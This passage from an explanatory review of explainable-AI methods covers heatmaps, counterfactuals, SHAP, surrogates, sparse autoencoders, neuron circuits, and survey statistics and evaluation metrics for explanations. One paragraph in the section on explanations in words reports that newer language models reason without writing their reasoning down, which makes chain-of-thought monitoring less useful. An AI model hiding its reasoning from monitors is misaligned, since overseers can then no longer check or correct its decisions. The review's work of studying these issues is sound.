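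Grad-CAM works with regions instead of pixels. It applies to convolutional networks, a common design for image models. Each layer of such a network produces a stack of maps showing where in the picture certain patterns appear. Grad-CAM takes the maps from the last convolutional layer and weights each one by the average gradient of a class score, such as the score for "dog", with respect to that map. It then adds up the weighted maps, discards negative values and stretches the result over the photo.

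Grad-CAM heatmaps are easy to read but coarse. In one widely used network the last maps are 7 by 7 cells, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of a typical input. A more basic limit of all heatmaps is that they show where the evidence is but not what it is. A bright patch on a dog's head doesn't show whether the network used the shape of the ears or the colour of the fur. People also expect the animal to be highlighted, so they may accept a heatmap that has little to do with the model. Nauta and colleagues cite the finding that some heatmaps look much like the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a photo without using the model.

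### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that leads to a different decision. The method takes the input, the model and the desired outcome, and searches for the smallest change that is enough:

find the x′ closest to x for which f(x′) ≥ 0.85

Changing the applicant's H from 0 to 1 raises the score from 0.80 to 0.90, which is above the cut-off, so the explanation is "you would have been approved with a long credit history". No other single change would lead to approval, yet H's Shapley value against the all-zero baseline was zero. The two methods do not contradict each other, because Shapley values divide up the applicant's current score, while the counterfactual search looks for a change that would raise it above the cut-off.

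The counterfactual also depends on the bank's cut-off, which is part of the deployed system, not the model. If the bank lowered the cut-off to 0.80, the applicant would not need to change anything.

Often several changes would work. Suppose the bank approved loans at 0.50. Someone whose only strength was a long credit history would score 0.30, and could reach the cut-off with either low debt (0.50) or a steady job (0.60). The method needs a rule for which change is "smaller", and the formula for *f* doesn't provide one. A program called DiCE returns a varied set of counterfactuals for the user to choose from.

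Real features also rarely change one at a time. The applicant can get a long credit history only by waiting, and closing old accounts to reduce debt might shorten it. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) notes that counterfactuals depend heavily both on how the method measures distance and on which features it assumes can change independently. A counterfactual also leaves out features that are already good enough. This one mentions neither the steady job nor the low debt, although the applicant would be refused without either.

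### Rules, surrogate trees and averages

A global surrogate is meant to imitate the model for all inputs, whereas LIME's surrogate imitates it only near one input. The usual method is to run many inputs through the model, record its decisions and train a small decision tree on them. For the bank's model, the tree would check for a steady job, then low debt, then a long credit history, and approve only applicants with all three. This tree reproduces all eight decisions but not the scores, so it doesn't show that the rejected applicant at 0.80 came closer to approval than the one at 0.20.

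The tree will usually differ from a real model in some cases. If it agrees with a neural network on 95% of applicants, its explanation is wrong for one in twenty, and those people can't tell this from the tree. Even perfect agreement would not prove that the tree and the network use the same reasons. If a steady job and low debt always went together in the records, a tree that used only debt could match a network that relied on employment.

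*Anchors* produces a local rule by searching for a short condition under which the decision almost always stays the same, whatever the other features are. For the applicant, one such rule is "if there is no long credit history, refuse". It covers four of the eight possible applicants and is right for all four. A rule's coverage is the share of cases it applies to, and its precision is the share of those cases it gets right. For a complicated model, a short, precise rule may cover very few people.

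A partial dependence plot shows the average effect of one feature on a model's predictions. For each possible value of the feature, the method gives everyone in the data that value and averages the predictions. If all eight kinds of applicant were equally common, the average score would be 0.35 without a steady job and 0.70 with one. That difference of 0.35 averages a gain of 0.40 for people with low debt and 0.30 for everyone else. An ICE (individual conditional expectation) plot shows this variation by drawing a separate line for each person, though the lines become hard to read with thousands of people.

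Many of these methods can also give different explanations for nearly identical cases. Sovrano and colleagues rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties. Decision trees, *Anchors*, DiCE and LIME got the lowest mark for stability, while SHAP got a 4. The researchers started with ChatGPT's estimates and revised them using their own judgement after reading the literature, so the marks are only a rough guide.

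### Prototypes and influential training examples

Some explanations consist of examples. A prototype is a typical case that stands for a group, such as a past borrower whose record resembles those of many others. Some image networks use prototypes to make their predictions. They compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, add up the similarities and choose the class with the highest total. Users can see which parts the network matched, but not why it rated them as similar. If two photos of a bird's wing share a colour, a shape and a background, the match may be based on any of these.

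A search for influential training examples looks for the training data that led to a prediction. The most direct method is to remove one example, retrain the model and measure how much the prediction changes. Suppose the bank had a simple model that predicted the share of similar past borrowers who repaid. If four of the five borrowers most like the applicant had repaid, the model would predict 4/5 = 0.80. Removing one of the four who repaid would lower the prediction to 3/4 = 0.75, while removing the one who defaulted would raise it to 4/4 = 1.00. The default therefore changes the prediction by 0.20, four times the 0.05 change from any single repayment. If the bank had recorded that default by mistake, this search would draw attention to that record.

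Retraining a large network without each training example in turn, to measure that example's effect on a prediction, would take far too long. Methods such as influence functions use gradients to estimate the effect, but the estimates can be poor for deep networks. In a large dataset, a single example tends to have very little effect, so a list of the ten most influential examples may leave out most of what shaped the prediction.

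### Interpretable models and the case against post-hoc explanation

The bank's formula is already an interpretable model, so it needs none of these methods. Other interpretable models include short decision trees, lists of rules and additive models, which use one curve per feature and add up the results. Each of these models is itself an exact explanation of all its predictions.

Cynthia Rudin, the computer scientist who led the 2021 survey that faulted other reviews for mixing up the two approaches, argues that people should use such models for high-stakes decisions wherever they can, instead of explaining black boxes. She says a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the black box in every case, the bank could use the explanation as its model and discard the black box. Keeping both also gives the bank two things to check instead of one. Rudin also argues that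 with tables of meaningful features, such as credit records, a carefully built simple model often does as well as a complex one, contrary to the common assumption that readable models are less accurate.

The argument that explanations must be wrong applies better to surrogates than to Shapley values. The 0.35 and 0.25 above are exactly right as measures of the inputs' average contributions. But they only summarize the bank's formula, and nobody could work out from them that it has a J·D term.

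Supporters of post-hoc methods accept part of this. Lundberg and Lee write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, but they are concerned with models that nobody can read. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that many of the most accurate classifiers are not interpretable. They also note that a method that works on any model lets people compare different models, including future ones, and that even a simple linear model is unreadable when thousands of features matter.

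This reply is strongest for large language models, because nobody knows how to build an interpretable model that can do what they do. When a lender has three facts about each applicant, or even thirty, Rudin's argument is stronger, and a lender that prefers a black box should first show that an interpretable model performs worse. An organisation that uses a language model can either explain it from outside or try to understand what happens inside it.

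### Concepts inside a network

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron produces a number, its activation, for every input. Concept-based methods search these activations for ideas that people recognise.

In a method called TCAV, the user picks the concept. To find out whether an image model uses stripes to recognise zebras, a researcher collects pictures with stripes and random pictures without them, and records the model's activations for both in one layer. A simple classifier then finds the direction that best separates the two groups. The researcher nudges the activations for zebra photos in that direction and counts how often the "zebra" score rises. If it rises for nearly all of them, the model is sensitive to stripes. However, TCAV can only test concepts that someone has thought of, and the direction may capture something else that often appears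 with stripes in the chosen pictures.

Sparse autoencoders find concepts without such a list. Researchers developed them because single neurons seemed impossible to interpret. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that individual neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores several unrelated concepts in the same neurons.

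A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network meant to undo this mixing. It converts the activations from one layer of the model into a much longer list of numbers called features. It is trained to rebuild the original activations accurately from that list while keeping almost all features at zero. For example, it might turn 4,096 activations into 32,768 features, of which only a few dozen are active for any one word. A person or a language model then reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and labels the feature, for example as "legal documents".

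The resulting explanation describes the autoencoder's approximation of the model's activations. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the problems this causes. The autoencoder never rebuilds the activations perfectly, and the part it misses remains unexplained. It may split one concept over several features, or absorb part of one concept into another, which again leaves features with mixed meanings. Researchers who want to follow a model through its training also need extra computing power to apply autoencoders at each stage.

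### Circuits and single neurons

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the steps a network takes to compute its output. Researchers look for a circuit, a small set of neurons or features that together produce a particular behaviour. To test a circuit, they replace the activations of everything outside it with average values and check whether the behaviour remains.

Arora and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, and a simple piece of grammar. After "The parents" the model should prefer "are", and after "The parent" it should prefer "is". They scored each neuron by its effect on the model's preference for the correct verb, kept the highest-scoring ones and measured

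faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything averaged out) / (full model − everything averaged out)

If the full model preferred "are" by 5 points, the circuit alone by 4.8 and the model with everything averaged out by 1, faithfulness would be (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.95. The team also ran the reverse test, averaging out the circuit and checking that the preference disappeared. About 200 neurons gave a near-perfect result on both tests. Neuron circuits were about as small as circuits of autoencoder features, contrary to the belief that neurons are too muddled to use. Neurons had done worse in earlier comparisons partly because researchers had measured at a different point in the network, where the circuits were about 100 times larger.

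The same team studied questions that take two steps, such as naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small groups of neurons that linked the city to its state, and changing those neurons' activations could change the model's answer. This is stronger evidence than a heatmap because the researchers predicted the effect of an intervention and then observed it. But both tasks are narrow, and every sentence in the grammar test followed one of four templates.

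*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer designs, and argues that what looked like unrelated meanings was often one meaning that had branched out. For example, one neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The essay presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

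In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published more detailed measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each word through only a few of its many specialised parts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those parts, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using a description, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage, but the test was easy because the comparison was with random text. Some neurons still had several unrelated meanings. Cammarata is also a co-author of this paper, so it is not independent support for the essay.

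Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached similar conclusions in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which examined both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron responded to a question about password-cracking software and to another about the Bible. In both cases it made the model more likely to say "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

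A model can still be hard to understand when its individual neurons are readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each word or piece of a word to keep the rise in their prediction error to 2.9% or less. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9% of its neurons, or about 14,000, while the largest needed 21.5%, or about 286,000. A person cannot read 286,000 descriptions to understand how a model processes one word, even if each description is accurate. Nobody outside Goodfire has yet tested the 90% estimate by labelling the neurons again.

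Neurons may be useful even without a full account of the network. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Anthropic's interpretability team used to work mainly towards a complete breakdown of a network into understandable parts. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now puts more weight on the practical aim of finding the causes of particular unwanted behaviours.

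### Explanations in words

Explanations in ordinary language are the easiest to read, but they are produced in very different ways. A program can insert Shapley values into a fixed sentence, such as "your steady job added 0.35 to your score". That sentence is exactly as faithful to the model as the values are. Researchers can also train a second model on explanations that people have written. The second model learns what people usually say about such cases, which may not match what the original model did.

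A language model can write its own explanation. If a user asks for reasons after the answer, the model produces a text that fits the answer, but that text need not match the computation behind it. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This is better evidence of how the model reached its answer, because the earlier steps are part of the model's input as it continues and can affect the result. If a bank used such a model to assess loans, an employee could check the written steps for a wrong figure or a forbidden reason.

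But a model can also reason without writing its reasoning down. A lending model might be influenced by an applicant's address but write only about credit history. The problem seems to be growing as models improve. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to monitor a model's activations directly.

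## Which methods, data and tasks the research covers

Research on explanation methods concentrates on neural networks, classification and images. Nauta and colleagues sorted their 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 by what each new method explained and what form its explanations took:

| What they recorded | Share of the 312 papers |
|---|---|
| Form of explanation | Feature importance 27%, heatmap 21%, localization 21%, text 12%, prototypes 11%, disentanglement 10%, graph 9%, decision rules 7%, decision tree 4% |
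| Model | Neural network 75%, any model 15%, tree ensemble 6% |
| Data | Images 41%, text 31%, tables 22%, time series 13%, graphs 10%, video 2% |
| Task | Classification 63%, regression 10%, recommendation 9%, generation 5%, clustering 3% |
| What the explanation covers | A single prediction 64%, some property of the model 30%, a model that explains itself 13%, the whole model through a surrogate 5% |

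Localization marks parts of the input as relevant or irrelevant without scoring them, for example by drawing a box around the dog in a photo. Disentanglement means training a network so that each number in its internal representation stands for one concept, such as an object's colour.

The shares for the 14 forms of explanation add up to 145% because a paper can fall into several categories. Three of the forms, feature importance, heatmaps and localization, show which parts of an input mattered. The share of papers using at least one of these three is between 27%, if the three groups of papers overlap as much as possible, and 69%, if they don't overlap at all.

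Much of this research deals with problems that the bank in the loan example doesn't have. The bank's records are a table, and only 22% of the papers worked with tables. Most papers would help the bank explain one applicant's 0.80, but very few would help it describe a whole model through a simpler one, as the surrogate tree does.

Nauta and colleagues also counted 49% of the papers as building interpretability into the model, but this supports Rudin's position less than it might seem to, because the category includes neural networks with attention or with a training penalty that keeps them sparse. Only 13% of the papers proposed a model that serves as its own explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues found something similar in a later sample of 617 papers. Half claimed to study models that are interpretable by construction, yet only 16% mainly studied anything other than neural networks. At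 least a third of the papers must therefore have made the claim while mainly studying neural networks, rather than formulas like the bank's.

### From attributions to the inside of networks

Moshkovitz and colleagues date their sample to 2023–2024, but their breakdown by conference includes ICLR 2025. Concept-based explanations, including sparse autoencoders, were the main topic of 31% of the papers. Mechanistic interpretability accounted for 19%, and feature attribution and saliency maps (heatmaps) for 18%. Only 2% to 3% were about data attribution, the search for influential training examples. In 77% of the papers, the main contribution was a new method.

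The two reviews counted attribution papers differently, so their figures of 27% and 18% do not show a decline. Nauta and colleagues classified papers by the form of explanation, and counted a paper under feature importance if its method produced importance scores for any purpose. Moshkovitz and colleagues counted only papers that were primarily about attribution. The reviews also drew on different conferences and kinds of paper.

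Concept-based methods are even harder to compare because the earlier scheme had no separate category for them. Nauta and colleagues put concepts under prototypes, along with influential training examples and nearest neighbours, and would probably have put a sparse autoencoder under disentanglement.

The later topics overlap too. Moshkovitz and colleagues suspect that many authors present work on sparse autoencoders as mechanistic interpretability. Together the two topics cover between 31% and 50% of the papers.

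Changes within the later sample are safer evidence, because the same language model answered the same questions about every paper:

| Conference | Mechanistic interpretability | Concept-based | Attribution and saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, 2023 to 2024 | 18% to 23% | 32% to 33% | 18% to 11% |
| ICML, 2023 to 2024 | 8% to 17% | 34% to 26% | 24% to 25% |
| ICLR, 2024 to 2025 | 20% to 30% | 28% to 34% | 15% to 15% |

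Mechanistic interpretability grew at all three conferences. Chance could explain the rise at any one of them, especially ICML, where the 2023 percentages imply a sample of only about 38 papers, but it is less likely to explain all three. Attribution fell at NeurIPS and hardly changed at the other two, so these figures do not show that researchers are abandoning it.

Part of the growth probably comes from interest in language models. In a smaller check on 2025 papers, Moshkovitz and colleagues found that mechanistic interpretability was the main topic of 27% of explainability papers at ACL, the language conference, but only 8% at the vision conference CVPR. Attribution was the main topic of 9% at ACL and 23% at CVPR.

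Together, the two reviews suggest that researchers at machine-learning conferences have moved some of their effort from showing which inputs mattered to studying what networks compute, but neither review can show how large the shift was.

Most papers on explainable AI still introduce new methods, but a growing number only apply or evaluate existing ones. Nauta and colleagues found no such papers from 2014 to 2016, but found 16 from 2019 and 29 from 2020.

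### What applied researchers use

People who need explanations for their own projects choose methods differently from people who invent them. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that used explanation methods. Feature attribution was the most common kind, with 24 users, compared with 10 for concept-based methods and 4 for mechanistic interpretability. Eighteen people had picked a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 16 because it was popular. Only 10 cited rigorous research behind it. The sample is small, and 24 of the 34 worked at universities, so the survey is weak evidence about companies.

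Reviews of applied research show the same pattern, although few count individual tools. *Explainable AI Approaches in Federated Learning* (Tunduny and Shibwabo, 2026) is an exception. Federated learning lets several organisations train one model without pooling their data. For example, banks could each train a loan model on their own records and share only the resulting parameters. Tunduny and Shibwabo found 26 studies, published up to 2024, that combined federated learning with explanations. In 19 (73%), the researchers applied existing techniques instead of developing new ones.

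An older and broader review by Islam, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), *A Systematic Review of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, lists 137 papers by field and by method. The tables in the two reviews yield these counts:

| Review | Papers | SHAP | LIME | Grad-CAM | At least one of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunduny and Shibwabo | 26 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 15 (58%) |
| Islam and colleagues | 137 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 17 (12%) |

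The two reviews cover different mixes of research, so the gap between 58% and 12% does not show that the three tools took over in a few years. Nearly half of the papers in the older review belonged to no particular field, and many of them introduced their own methods. Islam and colleagues list about 100 methods, most of which appear in a single paper. Applied researchers use far fewer techniques than method builders produce.

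Even in applied work, the choice of explanation method depends on the data and the model. In the federated learning studies, Grad-CAM appeared mainly in health care, where researchers often work with medical images. Of the three finance studies in the table of methods, two used decision trees and one used gradients, but none used SHAP, LIME or Grad-CAM.

Other recent reviews in finance describe a strong preference for SHAP but give no counts. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) reports that lenders and anti-money-laundering teams have widely adopted SHAP, while LIME appears in prototypes. It also describes institutions trying out language models to turn SHAP values into ordinary sentences for call-centre staff and compliance officers. *Deconstructing the Crystal Ball* (2025), a review of research on predicting which start-ups will succeed, calls SHAP the new mainstream technique. But it notes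 that many studies still use the importance scores built into tree ensembles, which describe the whole model and cannot explain a single prediction, and that a substantial share offer no explanation.

SHAP is attractive partly because the same calculation gives both local and global explanations. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025) gives the example of mortgage defaults, where interest rates might matter most overall while one client's risk comes mainly from unusually high debt. An analyst gets the global result by averaging each feature's absolute SHAP values over everyone in the data.

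For the bank, suppose all eight kinds of applicant are equally common and the baseline is again the applicant with no strengths. A steady job gets a SHAP value of 0.30 for the two applicants who have a job but not low debt, 0.35 for the two who have both, and 0 for the other four:

global importance of J = (2 × 0.30 + 2 × 0.35 + 4 × 0) / 8 ≈ 0.16

The same calculation gives 0.11 for low debt and 0.05 for a long credit history. The bank can report these averages to a regulator and give the rejected applicant the individual values, both of which depend on the baseline.

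Health care attracts more of this research than any other field. It accounts for 30 of the 72 papers that Islam and colleagues assigned to a specific field, compared with 10 for industry and 3 each for finance and the courts. *XAIR* (2023), a review of 227 reviews, found that about 23% concerned health care, 6% industrial settings and 4% security, while more than half dealt with no particular field. These figures count publications, which may not reflect how often each field uses explanations, since a bank has less reason than a university hospital to publish how it explains its decisions.

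### Why the classifications conflict

Every count above depends on how reviewers sort the methods, and they have never agreed on a scheme. *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) examined eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that contained or discussed such schemes. Some authors sort methods by how they work, such as by changing the input or by using gradients. Others sort them by what they produce, such as importance scores or examples. Others describe each method along several dimensions, including whether it is local or global and whether it works with any model. The rest combine these approaches.

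Papers classify LIME in different ways. Samek and Müller file it under surrogates, while McDermid and colleagues file it under feature importance. Both are right, because LIME fits a surrogate and then reports its coefficients as importance scores. Nauta and colleagues list it under both feature importance and localization, because on images it can show just the patches that mattered.

Mixed schemes for classifying methods are more problematic because their categories can overlap. Several that Speith examined list "visual explanation", "local explanation", "feature relevance" and "simplification" as alternatives, although LIME arguably fits all four.

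Authors who use similar categories can also classify the same method differently. McDermid and colleagues classify integrated gradients as gradient-based and DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activations with those for a reference input, as perturbation-based. Samek and Müller classify integrated gradients as perturbation-based and place DeepLIFT among methods that use the network's structure. Integrated gradients both changes the input and uses gradients, so either label could apply.

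Some labels are wrong. Tunduny and Shibwabo call Grad-CAM model-agnostic, meaning it works with any model, although they also describe it as a method for convolutional networks. Islam and colleagues correctly list it for neural networks only. Anyone who relied on the model-agnostic label might try Grad-CAM on the bank's formula, which has no layers to take a heatmap from.

Such labels can change a review's results. Tunduny and Shibwabo report that 23 of their 26 studies (89%) used post-hoc methods, but their table lists only 20 (77%) under that heading. The table also classes integrated gradients as built into the model, although researchers apply it to an already trained network. Moving the two studies that used it would bring the post-hoc total to 22 (85%) and leave only three studies with interpretable models.

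A classification can leave a kind of method out of the statistics. Nauta and colleagues gave counterfactual explanations no category because they regard a counterfactual as an answer to a different question, which can take any of the existing forms. Moshkovitz and colleagues did not ask about counterfactuals when coding their 617 papers. Neither review therefore shows how common they are in research, although 9 of the 34 people in the survey had used them. *Tertiary Review on Explainable Artificial Intelligence* adds counterfactuals to Nauta and colleagues' scheme and drops localization and white-box models, so its categories no longer match the original percentages.

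There are many taxonomies of explanation methods, partly because they serve different readers. Someone developing a method wants to know how existing ones work, while someone choosing a method for loan officers cares more about what the officers will see. Speith knew of six papers from 2021 that presented a taxonomy, and argued that the field is too varied for a single useful taxonomy. *XAIR* makes the same argument and proposes a taxonomy that classes both LIME and the concept-based method TCAV as feature importance. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes nine earlier surveys with taxonomies and presents its own.

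Schwalbe and Finzel (2023) tried to merge the schemes in *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence*. Speith also proposed a merged taxonomy, along with a searchable database and a decision tree for choosing a method. But a complete scheme soon becomes too large to give an overview. Sokol and Flach, for example, list more than 30 dimensions.

The most practical way to count papers is to record a few dimensions separately and allow several labels in each, as Nauta and colleagues did. The percentages then add up to more than 100%, but LIME can be labelled as both a surrogate and a set of scores.

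### What few papers cover

Speech is the clearest gap. Of the 617 papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues coded, less than 1% (about three, based on their percentages) demonstrated an application to speech. They found none when they checked CVPR and ACL.

More of the earlier papers covered time series, about 40 of the 312 (13%), but *Tertiary Review on Explainable Artificial Intelligence* still calls for methods designed for them. If the bank used five years of monthly account balances instead of three facts, LIME could switch off single months, but this would create account histories with sudden jumps that real customers rarely have. The same review calls for more work on point clouds, the sets of points in space that self-driving cars use to detect their surroundings, but does not give the number of papers on them. Only about six of the earlier papers dealt with video.

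Some of the gaps the tertiary review reports are less serious than they look. Seven of its 14 open combinations pair a form of explanation with tree ensembles or support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. One is feature plots for tree ensembles. But partial dependence plots, which are feature plots, work with any model, so a bank that uses a tree ensemble can already draw them.

Clustering was a task in 3% of the earlier papers, retrieval in 2% and anomaly detection in 1%. Nauta and colleagues added these three categories after they had finished coding, so they may have missed some papers. In clustering, a program groups similar cases without correct answers to learn from. If the bank grouped its customers this way, a method designed to explain a loan score would need adapting to explain why a customer belonged to one group and not another.

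Generation, in which a model produces text, images or other content, was the task in 5% of the earlier papers, or about 16, in a sample that ends in 2020. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 26% of their papers applied explanations to language, but they did not record whether the model wrote text or only classified it. There is no reliable count of research on explaining generated text.

Agents are even harder to find in the figures. The closest category is policy learning, in which a model learns what action to take in each situation, and it accounts for 5% of the earlier papers. Neither review has a category for language models that plan a task, use other software and act over many steps. Most methods that reviewers have counted explain one output at a time, but an agent's mistake may start with a choice it made twenty steps earlier.

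## Testing an explanation without people

About half of recent papers on explainable AI claim to test whether their explanations are faithful to the model. Two older reviews found much less testing, while a third found about as much, but each review counted something different:

| Review | Papers | What counted as a test | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adadi and Berrada (2018) | 381 | The paper evaluated its method and put a number on the result | 5% |
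| Nunes and Jannach | 190, from 1990–2017 | Any evaluation beyond toy examples | 21% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312, from 2014–2020 | Any quantitative evaluation of the explanations | 58% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617, from 2023–2024 | A claim to have evaluated faithfulness | 56% |

It is unclear exactly what the 5% measures. The table gives Nauta and colleagues' wording, but *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes the figure as the share of papers that explicitly focused on evaluation. That definition would exclude papers that introduced a method and also tested it, so the 5% may not be comparable with the later figures.

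Nauta and colleagues found that 33% of the papers they reviewed offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked reasonable and that the researchers may have picked for that reason. Quantitative evaluations appeared in 58%, or 181 papers, but most of these measured only one or two properties of the explanations. Seventy-three papers measured one, often how well the explanations matched human expectations, and 56 measured two.

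The 56% from Moshkovitz and colleagues is stricter than the 58% because it counts only tests of faithfulness. It is also looser, because a language model recorded what each paper claimed, so a paper probably counted if it compared explanations with human labels and called the result faithfulness. The similarity of the two figures therefore doesn't show that testing has stayed the same. About 17% of the later papers, or roughly 100, proposed new ways to measure explanations.

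People who use explanation methods often check them informally. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, of whom 15 had compared explanations with expert knowledge and 12 had used quantitative metrics. Eight had either not checked faithfulness or assumed it, and 15 said one difficulty was not knowing how to check an explanation's quality.

### Twelve properties of a good explanation

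Nauta and colleagues argue that an explanation isn't simply good or bad. They list twelve properties in three groups, each of which suggests a question about the bank's explanation to the rejected applicant:

| Group | Property | Question for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | Are these the model's real reasons? |
| | Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour does the explanation cover? |
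| | Consistency | Would the same application always get the same explanation? |
| | Continuity | Would very similar applicants get similar explanations? |
| | Contrastivity | Does it explain why the bank refused instead of approving? |
| | Covariate complexity | Does it use ideas that people understand, such as "low debt"? |
| Presentation | Compactness | Is it short enough to take in? |
| | Composition | Are its format and wording clear? |
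| | Confidence | Does it include a measure of certainty? |
| User | Context | Does it suit the needs of the person reading it? |
| | Coherence | Does it fit what people already believe about lending? |
| | Controllability | Can the reader correct it or ask for more? |

Some of these properties conflict. A complete explanation of a large model can't be compact, and a correct explanation of a badly trained model may not be coherent. Nauta and colleagues accept that researchers must make trade-offs, but ask them to give their reasons. They also describe Herman's proposal to get the content right before simplifying the explanation for its readers.

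### What the VXAI review found

Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed only evaluation methods that need no human participants. In January 2025 they searched Scopus, IEEE and ACM, mainly for existing surveys, then followed the surveys' references to the papers that introduced each metric. They reviewed 1,459 papers, screened 866 in full and included 362. Only six of the 362 came directly from the database search, and 317 came from following references. Researchers usually introduce a metric in a paper about a new explanation method, so the paper's title and abstract may not mention evaluation.

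The 362 papers contained more than 400 metrics, which the reviewers combined into 41 groups. They classified each group along three dimensions. One is the kind of explanation it suits: feature attributions, concepts, examples, surrogate models or text. Another is how much the test interferes with the model, from looking only at the explanation to retraining the model or requiring specially built data. The last is the aim of the test, and there are seven aims:

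- Parsimony: the explanation is short.
- Plausibility: it fits human expectations.
- Coverage: the method can explain every case.
- Fidelity: the explanation reflects the model's true reasoning.
- Continuity: similar cases get similar explanations.
- Consistency: repeated runs give the same explanation.
- Efficiency: the method is fast and widely applicable.

This list omits several of the twelve properties. Dembinsky and colleagues left out controllability and composition because they found no way to measure them without people. They merged correctness and completeness into fidelity because the two are hard to separate in practice. Their fidelity aim therefore includes tests of whether a surrogate gives the same outputs as the model, which Nauta and colleagues insist is not a test of correctness. A reader who sees "high fidelity" in a paper needs to find out whether the researchers measured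 correctness or completeness.

Of the 41 groups of metrics, 18 directly target fidelity and 12 plausibility, but only two address consistency and one efficiency. Twenty-five groups include metrics that suit feature attributions, but researchers had used only two groups on explanations written in ordinary language. The reviewers thought another 15 could be adapted to text, but nobody had tried.

Few metrics come with a threshold for a good score, which is a more serious gap. Researchers also disagree about how to combine several scores into one. Dembinsky and colleagues did not run the metrics themselves, so their review doesn't show which ones work best.

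### Deleting features

If an explanation ranks the features correctly, removing the most important ones first should make the model's score fall quickly. To test this, a researcher removes the features one at a time in the explanation's order, records the score after each step and calculates the area under the resulting curve. A smaller area means a faster fall and therefore a better ranking.

For the applicant with a steady job (J), low debt (D) and no long credit history (H), "removing" a feature can mean setting it to 0. An explanation that ranks the features J, D, H gives scores of 0.80, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.20. The last step changes nothing because H is already 0. The area, averaged over the three steps, is

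[(0.80 + 0.40)/2 + (0.40 + 0.20)/2 + (0.20 + 0.20)/2] / 3 ≈ 0.37

| Order of removal | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J, D, H | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| H, D, J | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Average of all six orders | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.48 |

The order J, D, H scores better than the average, which is what random rankings would score over many attempts. Nauta and colleagues recommend this comparison because an area of 0.37 means little by itself. Here, 0.37 is also the lowest possible area, but 30 features have more than 10³² orders, too many to try them all and find the best score.

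A good result shows that the score depends heavily on the top-ranked features, but not that the explanation's numbers are right, because the test uses only their order. The Shapley values of 0.35 for the job and 0.25 for low debt give an area of 0.37, and values of 100 and 2 would give the same area.

The test also depends on what replaces a deleted feature. Suppose that, instead of zeros, the bank used the values of an approved applicant with all three strengths. Replacing J and D would not change the score, since the original applicant already has both. Replacing H would raise it to 0.90, so H, which mattered least in the table, would become the only feature that mattered.

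A variant called single deletion removes each feature separately and compares the drop in the score with the feature's attribution. Removing J lowers the applicant's score by 0.40, and removing D lowers it by 0.30. Both drops are 0.05 larger than the Shapley values, because removing either feature also removes the full 0.10 that the model adds when both are present.

### Deleted inputs unlike the training data

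Every row of zeros and ones in the loan example describes a possible applicant, but a photo with a grey square over a dog's head may be unlike anything in the model's training data. If the model's confidence drops, the deletion test can't show whether the cause was the loss of the head or the unfamiliar grey square.

To avoid this problem, some researchers fill the gap with realistic content from an image generator or with values from other data. Hooker and colleagues instead remove the supposedly important features from all the training data, train a new model and measure how much accuracy drops. Inputs with missing features are then no longer unlike the data the model was trained on. But Nauta and colleagues point out that this no longer tests whether the explanation is correct for the original model. The shape of the removed area can also reveal the correct label, for example when the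 gap has the outline of a dog.

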